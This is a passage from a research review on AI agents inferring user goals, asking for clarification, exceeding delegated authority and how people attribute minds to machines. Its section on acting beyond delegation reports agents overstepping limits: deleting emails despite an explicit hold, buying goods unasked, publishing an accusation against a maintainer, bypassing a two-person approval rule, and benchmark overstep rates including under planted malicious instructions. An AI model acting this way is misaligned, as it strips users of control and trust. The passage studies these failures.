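The full reward is highest at 0.88, the probability given by Bayes' rule. Without the entropy term, the model would score best by assigning a probability of 1 after a single push.

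The researchers tested this with a helper that watched someone work in a simulated household, inferred their goal and joined in. With help from Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained this way, tasks finished 19.1% faster than without a helper. The same model without the training sped them up by 2.3%, and the much larger Gemini-3-Flash by 17.7%. Removing the entropy term reduced the trained model's gain to 5.2%. Allowing it only one guess at a time reduced the gain to 10.3%, because the helper could commit to the wrong goal before it had seen enough.

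Never settling on a goal can be just as harmful. In a simpler test, where the helper had to work out which two coloured blocks someone wanted to put together, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash did not speed up the task. Their predictions changed so often that the helper kept changing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. Models trained with MindZero's reward made the task 23.0% to 24.5% faster. Waiting for certainty would not have worked either, because the help would have come too late.

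Twelve people then did four of the household tasks themselves. They finished 19.7% faster with the trained model, 2.6% faster with the untrained one and 23.4% faster with Gemini-3-Flash. The difference between the trained model and Gemini was not significant. However, MindZero is less open-ended than Fu and colleagues' system. Its household tests assume a set of familiar kinds of goal, such as setting the table, and a language model determines which guesses are plausible. This prevents the trained model from explaining people's actions with absurd goals, such as washing an apple in the dishwasher, but it also makes unusual goals harder to infer when someone really has them.

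### Do agents find out what they weren't told?

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on travel planning. GPT-4o played a simulated user who started with a basic request and revealed preferences only indirectly. For example, someone who wanted a direct flight might mention having a tightly packed schedule. Agents could ask questions, search a database and then recommend one option for each part of the trip.

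The best agent, GPT-4o, scored 0.33 out of 1. No agent discovered more than 27% of the preferences by asking. When agents could recommend several options and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71, although it discovered only 15% of the preferences in total. It could score well by covering many possibilities without learning what the user wanted.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still have trouble. *AdaptArena* (2026) tested web agents that had to infer preferences from indirect signals. They succeeded on at most 15.6% of tasks, compared with 82.9% for agents that received the preferences directly. Some inferred the right preference but still failed because they made mistakes on the websites.

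*iPrefBench* separates details that an agent should infer from those it should ask about. It has 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, which contain 3,051 past events in the life of one fictional user. Reviewers checked whether each missing detail was in this history or could come only from the user. The agent could message a simulated user at any time.

The best of the seven agents, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right in only 47.7% of the tasks. It was right about 76% of the details it could infer and 51% of those it needed to ask about. It asked for only 44% of the information it could not have known, and about a third of what it asked for was unnecessary.

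Ning and colleagues then told two models to look for unanswered questions before they started.

| | Tasks fully right | Necessary details asked about | Share of requests that were necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 25.7% | 60.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to ask first | 53.8% | 85.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.2% | 21.2% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, told to ask first | 35.4% | 69.0% | 60.9% |

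Giving Qwen3.8-27B the 50 most relevant past events, rather than no history, raised its accuracy on details it could infer from 35% to 63%. The full history brought no further improvement, and with it the share of necessary details the model asked about fell from 33.6% to 21.2%. Its written reasoning often included the option of asking, followed by an argument for guessing from past behaviour.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompting was not enough, because models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They trained a model with two rewards. The first is larger when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, which teaches the model to ask useful questions. The second depends on whether the original query was ambiguous, which teaches it when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes another trained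 agent, which asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions. It decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of all instructions, underspecified and complete. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask.

Users may also leave out the goal, the context or a rule about what the agent must not do when they give agents computing tasks. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks, such as setting permissions for a folder or transcribing audio, and removed each of these elements or made it ambiguous. They ran five models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its context and tools). Agents succeeded 76.5% of the time when the instructions were complete.

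| What was unclear | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing | Estimated success when missing, if someone had answered the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 27.8% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Rules | 33.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so the last column assumes that an agent that asked would have done as well as it did with complete instructions, which may be optimistic. The zero for missing rules is partly a product of the design, because the researchers scored agents on rules that nobody had told them. Even so, the column shows a difference in what prompts agents to ask. Some agents asked when a missing goal stopped their work, but a missing rule doesn't stop the work, and agents finished 77.5% of those tasks, about as many as with complete instructions.

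How often agents asked for clarification also depended on the harness. With one called NullClaw, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% with the others. In a similar test of coding agents, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that cues about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected the agents' behaviour.

### What simulated users leave out

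Most of these tests use a language model in place of the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked this practice by having 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulated users gave the agent more information at the start than people did, were more polite, and complained less when it made mistakes. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Doing well with simulated users may not show that an agent can work out what a terse or impatient person wants.

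The agent appeared to perform worse with some simulators than with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which simulators trained on real conversations lowered assistants' apparent performance. The study's explanation was that these simulators were more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also saw lower success with specialized simulators, but thought these were bad at playing complicated roles.

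Automatic scoring was also a poor guide to what people thought. When the software scored an interaction as a failure, people judged it successful 71% of the time. When it scored one as a success, people judged it a failure or only partly successful 33% of the time.

The simulated user in *iPrefBench* avoids one of these problems because it answers only what the agent asks. Of 89 answers checked, 97% were accurate and complete and added nothing extra. But its preferences are fully settled, and extra questions are no burden to it. A real user may not have decided how many guests to invite, or may give up on an assistant that asks too much. The test also makes inference easier than in practice, because the researchers edited the history wherever it did not show a clear preference.

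### Typical users, old habits and approval

Many errors come from treating the user as typical. In one *iPrefBench* task, an agent had to book a trip without being told the dates. It accepted the dates already in the app without considering that the user might want others. In another, the user asked for a ride with friends, and the agent assumed there were at most four people when there were five. Guesses like these will be right for many people, so a test with average users could miss the problem. *iPrefBench* exposes it by choosing correct answers that differ from the app's defaults wherever possible.

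Stored memory can cause the opposite problem, when an agent has a record of the user's old habits but doesn't detect that they have changed. One agent, asked to record the user's usual morning workout, started recording a run. The user had run most mornings but had switched to cycling during the last month.

An agent that counts every workout equally will take a long time to notice such a change. After 200 runs and ten rides, it would give cycling a probability of about 0.05. If a workout's weight halved with every five workouts that followed it, the probability would be 0.75. But five rides during a holiday would then raise it to 0.5. A robot arm that allows for people changing their minds faces the same trade-off.

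Longer histories can be harder for models to use. *Disentangling Long-Term Memory via Latent Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports a test in which models had to infer preferences from scattered clues. GPT-5-Chat scored 45.6 with about 32,000 tokens of history and 41.4 with about 128,000.

An agent can also mistake what a user approves for what the user wants. Suppose it books a table for two by default, and the user would have liked to bring a friend but doesn't change the booking. As with the robot arm that always headed for the cup, the history now records the machine's choice as the user's, so the agent has less reason to ask next time. None of the benchmarks described here tests for this, and *iPrefBench* could not, because its history includes only what the fictional user did without an agent.

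One remedy is to record who chose each detail and give less weight to the agent's own choices, much as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues exclude the assistant's actions from its evidence about the person's goal. The user's acceptance of a booking for two is still some evidence, since someone expecting six guests would probably have changed it. A correction from two to six would be much stronger evidence.

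## Acting without being asked and exceeding what was delegated

An agent that works out every missing detail correctly can still do something the user never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has also archived several threads and deleted some emails. Emily checks and finds that the threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. The agent was right about what she wanted, but she had asked only for suggestions.

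The agent has to understand both what Emily wants and what authority she has delegated to it, meaning the actions she has allowed it to take on her behalf. It can be right about one and wrong about the other.

| | Within the agent's authority | Outside the agent's authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Right about what Emily wants** | Suggests deleting a promotion | Deletes the promotion |
| **Wrong about what Emily wants** | Suggests deleting a contract she needs | Deletes the contract |

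Emily can quickly reject a wrong guess if the agent stays within its authority, but if it doesn't, she depends on every guess being right. Greater confidence doesn't give the agent permission to act. However, the ask-or-act rule described earlier would let a sufficiently confident agent delete the promotion unless its designer had separately ruled that out.

Zhang and colleagues argue that even if Emily lost nothing, such actions weaken her control over the agent and her trust in it, and that at work she may have to answer for whatever it does. Agency law similarly requires people who act for others to remain subject to the control of the person they represent.

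However, users can't list everything they allow. Someone who asks for a restaurant booking presumably lets the agent give the restaurant their name. So the agent also has to infer its authority from incomplete instructions, and people may disagree about where that authority ends. In one test run, a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and the AI also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. A human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but an AI reviewer did not.

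### Levels of initiative

Proactive assistance is help a machine gives or offers before anyone asks for it. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes preparing, suggesting and executing. The table adds waiting and separates a general offer of help from a request to approve a particular action.

| Level | What the machine does | Example with an inbox |
|---|---|---|
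| Wait | Does nothing until the user asks | Leaves the inbox alone |
| Prepare | Gathers material without showing it or changing anything | Makes a list of old promotions |
| Offer | Asks whether the user wants help | Asks whether to help clear the inbox |
| Ask for approval | Proposes a specific action and waits | Shows 12 promotions and asks whether to delete them |
| Act | Carries out the action without asking | Deletes the 12 promotions and reports it |

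The right level can vary between tasks. Oh and colleagues give the example of a developer who lets an agent edit test code freely but wants to review any change to the application itself. Even preparation can go too far, because the agent may have to read things the user considers private.

These levels combine who starts the help with who approves the action. People can welcome a machine that starts helping without being asked and still want to approve what it does.

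### When the machine starts

Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016), in *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, compared three triggers for a robot's help. Eighteen people sat across a table from a two-armed robot and arranged objects on a food tray to match a picture. Each person worked with all three versions, and the order varied between people:

- With help on request, the robot acted only when the person said, "Robot, can you help me?"
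- With reactive help, it acted when the person took longer than expected to reach the next step, which the researchers treated as a sign of difficulty.
- With proactive help, it acted whenever it could do so without conflicting with the person's movements.

Thirteen of the 18 participants liked the proactive robot best, and 14 liked the reactive one least. Some described the reactive robot as "lazy" or "hesitant". Each task included one object that only the robot could move, and the reactive robot did little more than move it. It averaged 1.2 actions in the four-object task and 1.6 in the six-object task. The proactive robot averaged 2.2 and 3.0, about half the work.

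When people had to ask for help, they also gave the robot about half of the work, but they spent more time waiting and finished later than with the proactive robot. People preferred proactive to reactive help even though task times with those two robots were similar, so speed does not explain the preference. Their ratings of the collaboration seemed to follow how much the robot contributed.

This robot had little opportunity to overstep. It knew the finished layout in advance, the researchers had told participants it would decide when to help, and a person could usually move a misplaced object back. Twelve participants said they preferred to let the robot take the initiative, but it decided only when to do work that everyone had already agreed on. People still adapted to it. One participant moved more slowly with the reactive robot to give it time to help, which would have made the robot's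 measure of difficulty less accurate.

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) used skin conductance, which is sensitive to mental load, and mouse movements to try to detect when people needed help. Thirty-two people answered five-option general-knowledge questions. When the estimated load passed a threshold, a message offered them help. Those who accepted could select any part of the question, and a small language model explained it.

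The system adjusted the threshold after every question. If it had offered no help and the person answered wrongly, the threshold fell by 4, which made offers more likely. If the person declined help and answered correctly, the threshold rose by 4. If the person accepted help, it fell by 1 after a correct answer and by 2 after a wrong one.

Participants first answered 20 questions that calibrated the system to them, and got 41% right. They then answered three more sets of 20, in random order. One set used the normal rules for when to help, one reversed them so that help was badly timed, and one changed the threshold at random.

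| | Well-timed help | Random timing | Badly timed help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 62% | 55% | 51% |
| Offers accepted | 68% | 44% | 39% |
| Accuracy in detecting whether people needed help | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| Needs for help that the system missed | 21% | 43% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 62% reflects both the help and its timing, and perhaps some practice, since the calibration questions always came first. The well-timed system's advantage of 7 to 11 percentage points over the other two versions is a fairer measure of the effect of timing. That system was still wrong about whether people needed help on nearly four questions in ten. It made about 14 offers per 20 questions, and a system can miss few of the people who need help simply by offering it often. It also had to know whether each answer was right, information that a program helping someone write a letter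 would not have.

Some participants began to wait for help. One "kept waiting for it" during a set in which it sometimes didn't appear, and another felt relaxed because the AI would help anyway. The system treated pauses in mouse movement as a sign of difficulty, so waiting may itself have made an offer of help more likely, even if the participant didn't need it. Accepting that offer then lowered the threshold for the next one.

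Twenty-two participants valued the proactive help, while three wanted more control over when it appeared. The system decided when to offer help, but participants could decline or ignore any offer.

### When the machine acts without approval

Oh and colleagues tested how much people trust an agent that does the right thing without the approval its user has asked for. Thirty students and professionals read logs of agents at work over a simulated week and rated their trust on a 5-point scale after days 2, 4 and 7. The agents' results were always correct, but some actions ignored what the user had said about asking first.

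In one log, a user taking a language class told the agent to get confirmation before adding any review session or reminder. On day 2, the agent proposed a 15-minute session and waited for approval. On day 4, it added a session and a reminder without asking, then reported what it had done. Neither addition clashed with anything in the calendar.

When an agent went from respecting such a preference to ignoring it, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. When it went from ignoring the preference to respecting it, trust rose by 1.27. In logs where the agent respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the last action as appropriate. One participant said there was no major harm, but "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

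These participants judged how an agent acted during someone else's week. In the language-class log, the user also repeated the instruction the day before the agent ignored it, which made the breach hard to miss. People might react less strongly to an agent that missed a preference they had only hinted at.

The same participants were willing to let an agent work unasked if it did not interfere with their work. They accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 26.7% of cases, but help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even when it needed correcting in the morning.

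In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students delegate tasks to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students gave ratings from 1 to 5 after each task.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
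| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students raised this as a concern, and 18 wanted a preview. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without approval.

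The task did include sending the email, and one student acknowledged telling OpenClaw to send it but still thought it should have paused for a review. In the language-class log the agent ignored an explicit limit, but here the instruction allowed more than the student was comfortable with. An agent can therefore follow instructions literally and still exceed what the user thinks they have delegated.

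The researchers suggest that people want to approve an action first when it is hard to undo and other people will see it. Checking an assignment had higher stakes than sending the email, but students could verify the agent's answer before submitting anything. This is plausible, but the email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the drop in trust may have been a reaction to the email itself. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with a version of OpenClaw that did not show its actions for approval.

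Students noticed smaller actions too. Eight were surprised that OpenClaw had saved their schedule as a file, and several were concerned that it had read financial documents unrelated to the tuition deadline.

### Documented cases

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures outside the laboratory in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, using two public collections of reported AI incidents. They searched by product name, tag and words in the title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then checked the sources behind each one and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its interaction with people.

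The researchers developed 12 categories of failure from these incidents, and one incident could belong to several. Two of them independently coded a fifth of the incidents as a check. Their agreement on the categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Boundary violation was the largest category, with 261 incidents. In these, an agent reached further or did more than the user understood they had delegated. The user was involved in each of the agent's actions in 170 of the incidents, and the agent worked more independently in the other 91.

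A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood, and it bought a dozen through a delivery service, charging about $31 to his card. The agent may have been right that he wanted eggs, but he had asked it only to find them. In another case, the maintainer of a software project rejected a coding agent's contribution because an AI had written it. The agent then looked up information about him and published a post accusing him of discrimination.

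The category also includes wrong guesses about what people want. An Asian student asked an image generator to make her headshot more professional, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. So not all of the 261 incidents resemble Emily's, where the agent correctly identified what the user wanted but had no permission to do it.

In another 44 incidents, authority spread beyond its original purpose. Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's access rights, which let it do much more than anyone had asked of it. With those rights, it bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

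Some actions affect people who never delegated anything. One agent removed another member from a waiting list while testing what it could do with a booking system, and it could not restore that person's place.

Wang and colleagues warn that their counts show which failures became public, not how common each failure is in use. Boundary violations make up 38% of the incidents at both levels of autonomy, but they could still be more common at one level, because nobody knows how many tasks at each level passed without incident. The search also missed cases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records it had passed over and found 23 that met their criteria, which suggests that it missed about 230 in total.

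In one incident in the collection, Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research", made a request very like Emily's. She had used OpenClaw on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before connecting it to her larger, real inbox in February 2026. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it deleted more than 200 emails.

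Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone, but it continued, so she had to run to her computer and shut down its processes. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot of a command, labelled "Nuclear option", to trash everything in the inbox from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep.

The reported cause was a step called context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software around it condenses older material when a task runs long. Çıtak (2026) explains in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* that the agent lost its safety constraints in this step while processing a large volume of data. The test inbox was apparently too small to cause the problem, so weeks of good behaviour there were poor evidence of how the agent would behave with the real one.

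Afterwards the agent admitted violating her instruction and promised not to do so again, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Such a promise offers little protection if the software can drop the next instruction in the same way.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Since incident reports cannot provide a rate, Zhang and colleagues built a test, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded what a well-meaning user delegated. They wrote a contract for each case:

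A = (I, C, O)

An agent completes a task if it meets at least one of the task's success criteria. It oversteps if it takes any action the user didn't authorize, whether or not harm follows. In one example, a user lets an agent consult an online forum about a programming error. The agent finds the right fix but also posts the user's sensitive code in a reply, so it both completes the task and oversteps.

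The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks by varying the setting, the consequences and the pressure on the agent to overstep. They ran every task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In each task, the unauthorized action was technically possible but not necessary to complete the task. A language model played the user, who replied only when the agent made contact and always refused proposals to overstep.

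Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs. Rates for individual combinations of model, effort and harness ranged from 10.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) to 26.6% (GLM 5.3). Agents overstepped about as often in runs where they completed the task (19.1%). Extra reasoning barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the type of pressure. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs when the pressure was ordinary, such as a vague instruction or a permitted method that took more steps than a shortcut. The rate was 17.6% when someone had planted malicious instructions in the material.

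In another 91 pairs, the tasks differed in whether overstepping would cause direct harm, such as a loss of money or data. The overstepping rates were 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without, which is not a significant difference. More than a third of all the overstepping occurred in tasks without direct harm, so a test that measured only damage would have missed it.

The 19.2% rate may not hold for everyday use, although Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one of them. The researchers built pressure into every task and derived each one from a case in which an agent had already failed, so everyday requests are probably easier on average. But the test counts only actions listed in advance, so agents may have overstepped in ways it did not record. The runs were also limited to about five minutes, too short for some of the problems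 that arise in longer tasks.

*SNARE* (2026) reports a nearly identical figure for coding agents, which took unauthorized actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. Its scenarios were also designed to provoke this behaviour, so the similar figures do not confirm that agents overstep this often in ordinary tasks.

How often an agent oversteps depends heavily on whether the user states the limits. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave the coding agent Claude Code pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do. Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of the tasks without this statement and in none of the tasks with it. Stating limits clearly therefore seems worthwhile, although an agent can lose them during a long task, as in Yue's case.

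Agents are also poor at judging how much initiative a particular user wants. Oh and colleagues built Proactivity-Gym, in which agents help simulated users for 7 to 10 days. The users differ in how far they let the agent go on each task. Claude Opus 5 matched the preferred level 52.4% of the time, and the other models did so 39% to 51% of the time. Higher reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for useful work from 50.0 to 58.9 out of 100, but its scores for respecting preferences levelled off.

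Language models that rated how trustworthy the agents seemed were not very sensitive to this failure. Their ratings correlated with how useful the work was, at 0.70. But the people who read the logs lost trust after a single breach, so developers who rely on AI judges may overlook behaviour that users mind a great deal.

Asking the user is an obvious remedy, and agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped less often when they asked. They consulted the user before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and type of task. This does not prove that asking prevented the overstepping, since whatever makes an agent ask may also make it more careful. The simulated user also had instructions to refuse the unauthorized action, whereas a real user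 might approve it because of how the agent worded the request.

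## How people respond to machines that seem to have a mind

Whether users check a machine's proposals depends partly on what they think the machine is. Like machines, people infer goals from behaviour, and they do so even when watching objects that have no goals. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites the Heider–Simmel animation, whose viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape in the movements of triangles and circles. The participant in the candy experiment who felt that the robot "wanted" something was doing the same with a robot arm.

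Fluent language strengthens the impression that a machine has a mind. The review uses the term "ELIZA effect", after an early chatbot, for reading more understanding or empathy into a program than its workings justify. Crediting a machine with mental capacities is more generally called mind attribution.

### Intelligence and experience

Psychologists study mind attribution by asking people to rate how capable different beings are of many mental states, then looking for ratings that rise and fall together. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) found two main groups of ratings. One is intelligence, often called agency, which covers planning, reasoning and remembering. The other is experience, which covers feelings such as pain, pleasure and fear. People typically credit adults with plenty of both, children with moderate experience but limited agency, and machines with some agency and almost no experience,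 according to *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* (Oudah, Makovi and colleagues, 2024).

Seeing a machine as able to think can affect reliance differently from seeing it as able to feel. People deciding whether to accept a machine's answer want to know whether it is likely to be right. Memory and reasoning seem relevant to that, but feelings do not, and they may even count against the machine if people think an emotional adviser is volatile or biased. Feelings matter more when the question is how to treat the machine, such as whether switching it off would hurt it. A design change that makes a machine seem both cleverer and more sensitive could therefore increase reliance in some ways and reduce it in others.

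### Who takes a chatbot's advice

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) measured both dimensions and how people used advice. They asked 410 US adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

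Participants also rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states. About half did this before the advice task and the rest afterwards. On average they gave it 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. For consciousness, 43% chose the lowest possible score.

The advice conflicted with the participant's first answer on 38.6% of questions, and participants reversed 58.3% of those answers. Accuracy did not significantly improve (62.7% before the advice, 63.1% after), because the advice was right only 62.5% of the time. These averages imply that a typical participant changed about nine answers, correcting four or five mistakes and introducing four or five new ones.

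When two people disagree about a question with two options, one of them must be right, so it is possible to estimate the ratios used earlier to measure appropriate reliance. Relative AI reliance was about 60% and relative self-reliance about 43%, which means participants gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones. They accepted advice about as often in the second half of the task as in the first, and those who happened to receive better advice did not accept more of it. However, they had little chance to learn, because the only feedback they received was on attention checks.

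People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took its advice more often. Among people who attributed little experience to it, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher took its advice roughly 3 percentage points more often. People who attributed more experience to it took its advice less often, though the evidence for this was weaker.

Attributed consciousness had a slight negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), too small to establish a negative link. But there was strong evidence against a positive link. The data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one (a Bayes factor of about 50). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that consciousness ratings combine judgments of intelligence and experience, which are associated with advice-taking in opposite directions and may cancel out.

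People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT reported more trust in its advice in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not take more of its advice. Measuring only reported trust would have suggested that an AI system's apparent consciousness makes people rely on it.

All these links are correlational. Someone who already finds ChatGPT useful may both take its advice and rate it as intelligent, without either causing the other. The study did not report whether participants who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more wrong advice. Since about half of the reversals were mistakes, taking more advice probably meant more over-reliance, but participants with a high opinion of ChatGPT may have been better or worse than others at choosing which advice to take. The results may not extend to advice about relationships or mental health, where people might value an adviser that seems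 to have feelings.

### Money sent to a bot

To show that an impression of a mind changes behaviour, researchers have to create the impression themselves. Oudah and colleagues did so in two games played for money. In the trust game, the player decides how much of a sum to send to a bot. The amount triples, and the bot decides how much to return. If the player sends $10, the bot receives $30, and the player gets back $15 if the bot returns half or nothing if it keeps everything. In the dictator game, the player decides how much to give and the bot makes no decision, so any gift is an act of generosity.

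In one experiment, 730 people played a dictator game and a trust game with bots whose pictures ranged from mechanical to fully human-like. The average gift in the dictator game rose with the experience people saw in the picture, and the average amount sent in the trust game rose with the agency they saw. People saw more experience but slightly less agency in an eerie, almost human picture than in the one just before it on the scale, and the average amount they sent in the trust game dropped.

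Pictures also differ in other ways, such as attractiveness, so the researchers recruited another 150 people and varied a written description instead. It said whether the bot could feel pain and whether it could plan actions and control itself. People sent more in the trust game to bots described as able to plan, and gave more in the dictator game to bots described as able to feel pain. Each effect appeared whether or not the bot was described as having the other ability. With these descriptions, the choice of picture no longer made a detectable difference.

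This is causal evidence that attributing agency to a bot makes people more willing to risk money. But the risk to players was that the bot would keep the money, not that it would make a mistake. The games involved no advice that could be right or wrong, so they show a form of trust that people act on, but not over-reliance.

The dictator-game result resembles how some people treat companion chatbots. Freire and colleagues describe an analysis by Laestadius and colleagues of 582 posts about mental health from an online community for users of Replika, one such chatbot. Some users acted as though Replika had emotions and needs they had to attend to, and occasionally put those needs before their own. The posts cannot show how common this is, because they came from people who chose to write them. But they suggest that attributing experience to a machine could affect how much people do for it,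 even if it doesn't make them believe its answers.

### Impressions, credibility and stated trust

Designers often assume that people will trust a machine more if it seems to understand them. *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust* (2020) objects that this assumption is based on how people trust each other, without enough evidence that it applies to robots. It cites a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, in which a robot's performance had the largest influence on trust. But the meta-analysis may have captured trust based on evidence of reliability and missed trust based on feelings.

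A machine that anticipates people well usually also works better, so the effects of its apparent understanding and its performance are hard to separate. In the online game described earlier, people gave the predictive robot higher trust ratings, but their teams also finished sooner with it.

In *The robotic mentalist*, Finkel and Krämer (2022) varied only what people learned about a robot beforehand. Their 200 participants, mostly students, read one of three descriptions of Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper was described as responding mechanically to events, acting on its own interests without understanding anyone else's, or understanding that other people have their own beliefs. Picture stories reinforced the description. In one, somebody moves a muffin while another person is not looking, and participants had to predict where Pepper would say that person would search. Only the robot described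 as understanding beliefs would name the box where the person had last seen the muffin.

Pepper then asked each participant about someone they wanted to buy a present for, and recommended the same three gift vouchers to everyone. The descriptions had no significant effect on how competent, trustworthy or caring people thought Pepper was, how suitable they thought the vouchers were, or whether they would buy one. They did affect how much empathy people saw in the robot. Ratings differed by about half a point on a 7-point scale between the mechanical description and the one in which Pepper understood beliefs.

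The researchers also told half of the participants that a company selling vouchers was supporting the robot, and told the rest that it was a student project. This made no significant difference either. Across both groups, 84% said the robot itself had decided which vouchers to show them.

A quiz came closer to measuring reliance. Participants could give up 10 points to get Pepper's hints on four true-or-false questions worth 10 points each. Of roughly 67 people per group, 36 asked for help from the mechanical robot, 50 from the one with its own interests and 45 from the one that understood others. Finkel and Krämer report no significant difference, but their p-value of 0.448 matches a test that includes only the people who asked for help. Including those who declined gives a p-value close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The quiz therefore does not settle whether seeming to have a mind makes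 people seek a robot's help. It also cannot show over-reliance, because the researchers ended the task before Pepper gave any hints.

Finkel and Krämer describe an earlier experiment by Mou and colleagues (2020) that did find a change in behaviour. People estimated prices, and when a robot disagreed, they revised their estimates more often if it had previously shown that it could recognize someone's false belief. Finkel and Krämer suggest that the conversation in their own experiment may have absorbed people so much that they forgot the description. Their robot also thanked everyone in the same scripted way, which gave no sign that it understood what they had said.

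Pipitone, Geraci and colleagues (2023), in *Robot's Inner Speech Effects on Human Trust and Anthropomorphism*, made a robot's apparent thinking audible during a task. Fifty-one people used a tablet to set a virtual table with the robot Pepper. If someone asked it to put the knife on the wrong side of the plate, one version only asked whether they really wanted to break the rule. The other first said aloud, in a different voice, what the person's intention might be: they either did not know the rule or were testing it.

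| | With spoken reasoning: before | After | Without it: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (0 to 100) | 65.6 | 74.5 | 67.8 | 76.4 |
| How alive the robot seemed (1 to 5) | 3.20 | 3.76 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| How intelligent it seemed (1 to 5) | 3.89 | 4.18 | 4.16 | 4.02 |

Spoken reasoning made the robot seem more alive and more intelligent, but trust rose by about the same amount without it. None of the participants had met a robot before, so the novelty may have raised trust in both groups. The comparison is also weak because many people dropped out of the group without spoken reasoning, leaving 18 people, compared with 33 in the other group. The participants did not have to decide whether to accept an answer that might be wrong.

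Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel*, showed 270 Reddit users a post about COVID-19 vaccines with an AI assistant beside it. The assistant displayed either a summary alone or a summary, topic tags and a fact-check. For about half of the participants, it also displayed a short rationale for its output. Showing three functions made people see the assistant as more multifunctional, the only main effect that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The rationale had almost no effect on how intelligent the assistant seemed, but a quarter of the people who received one did not report seeing it.

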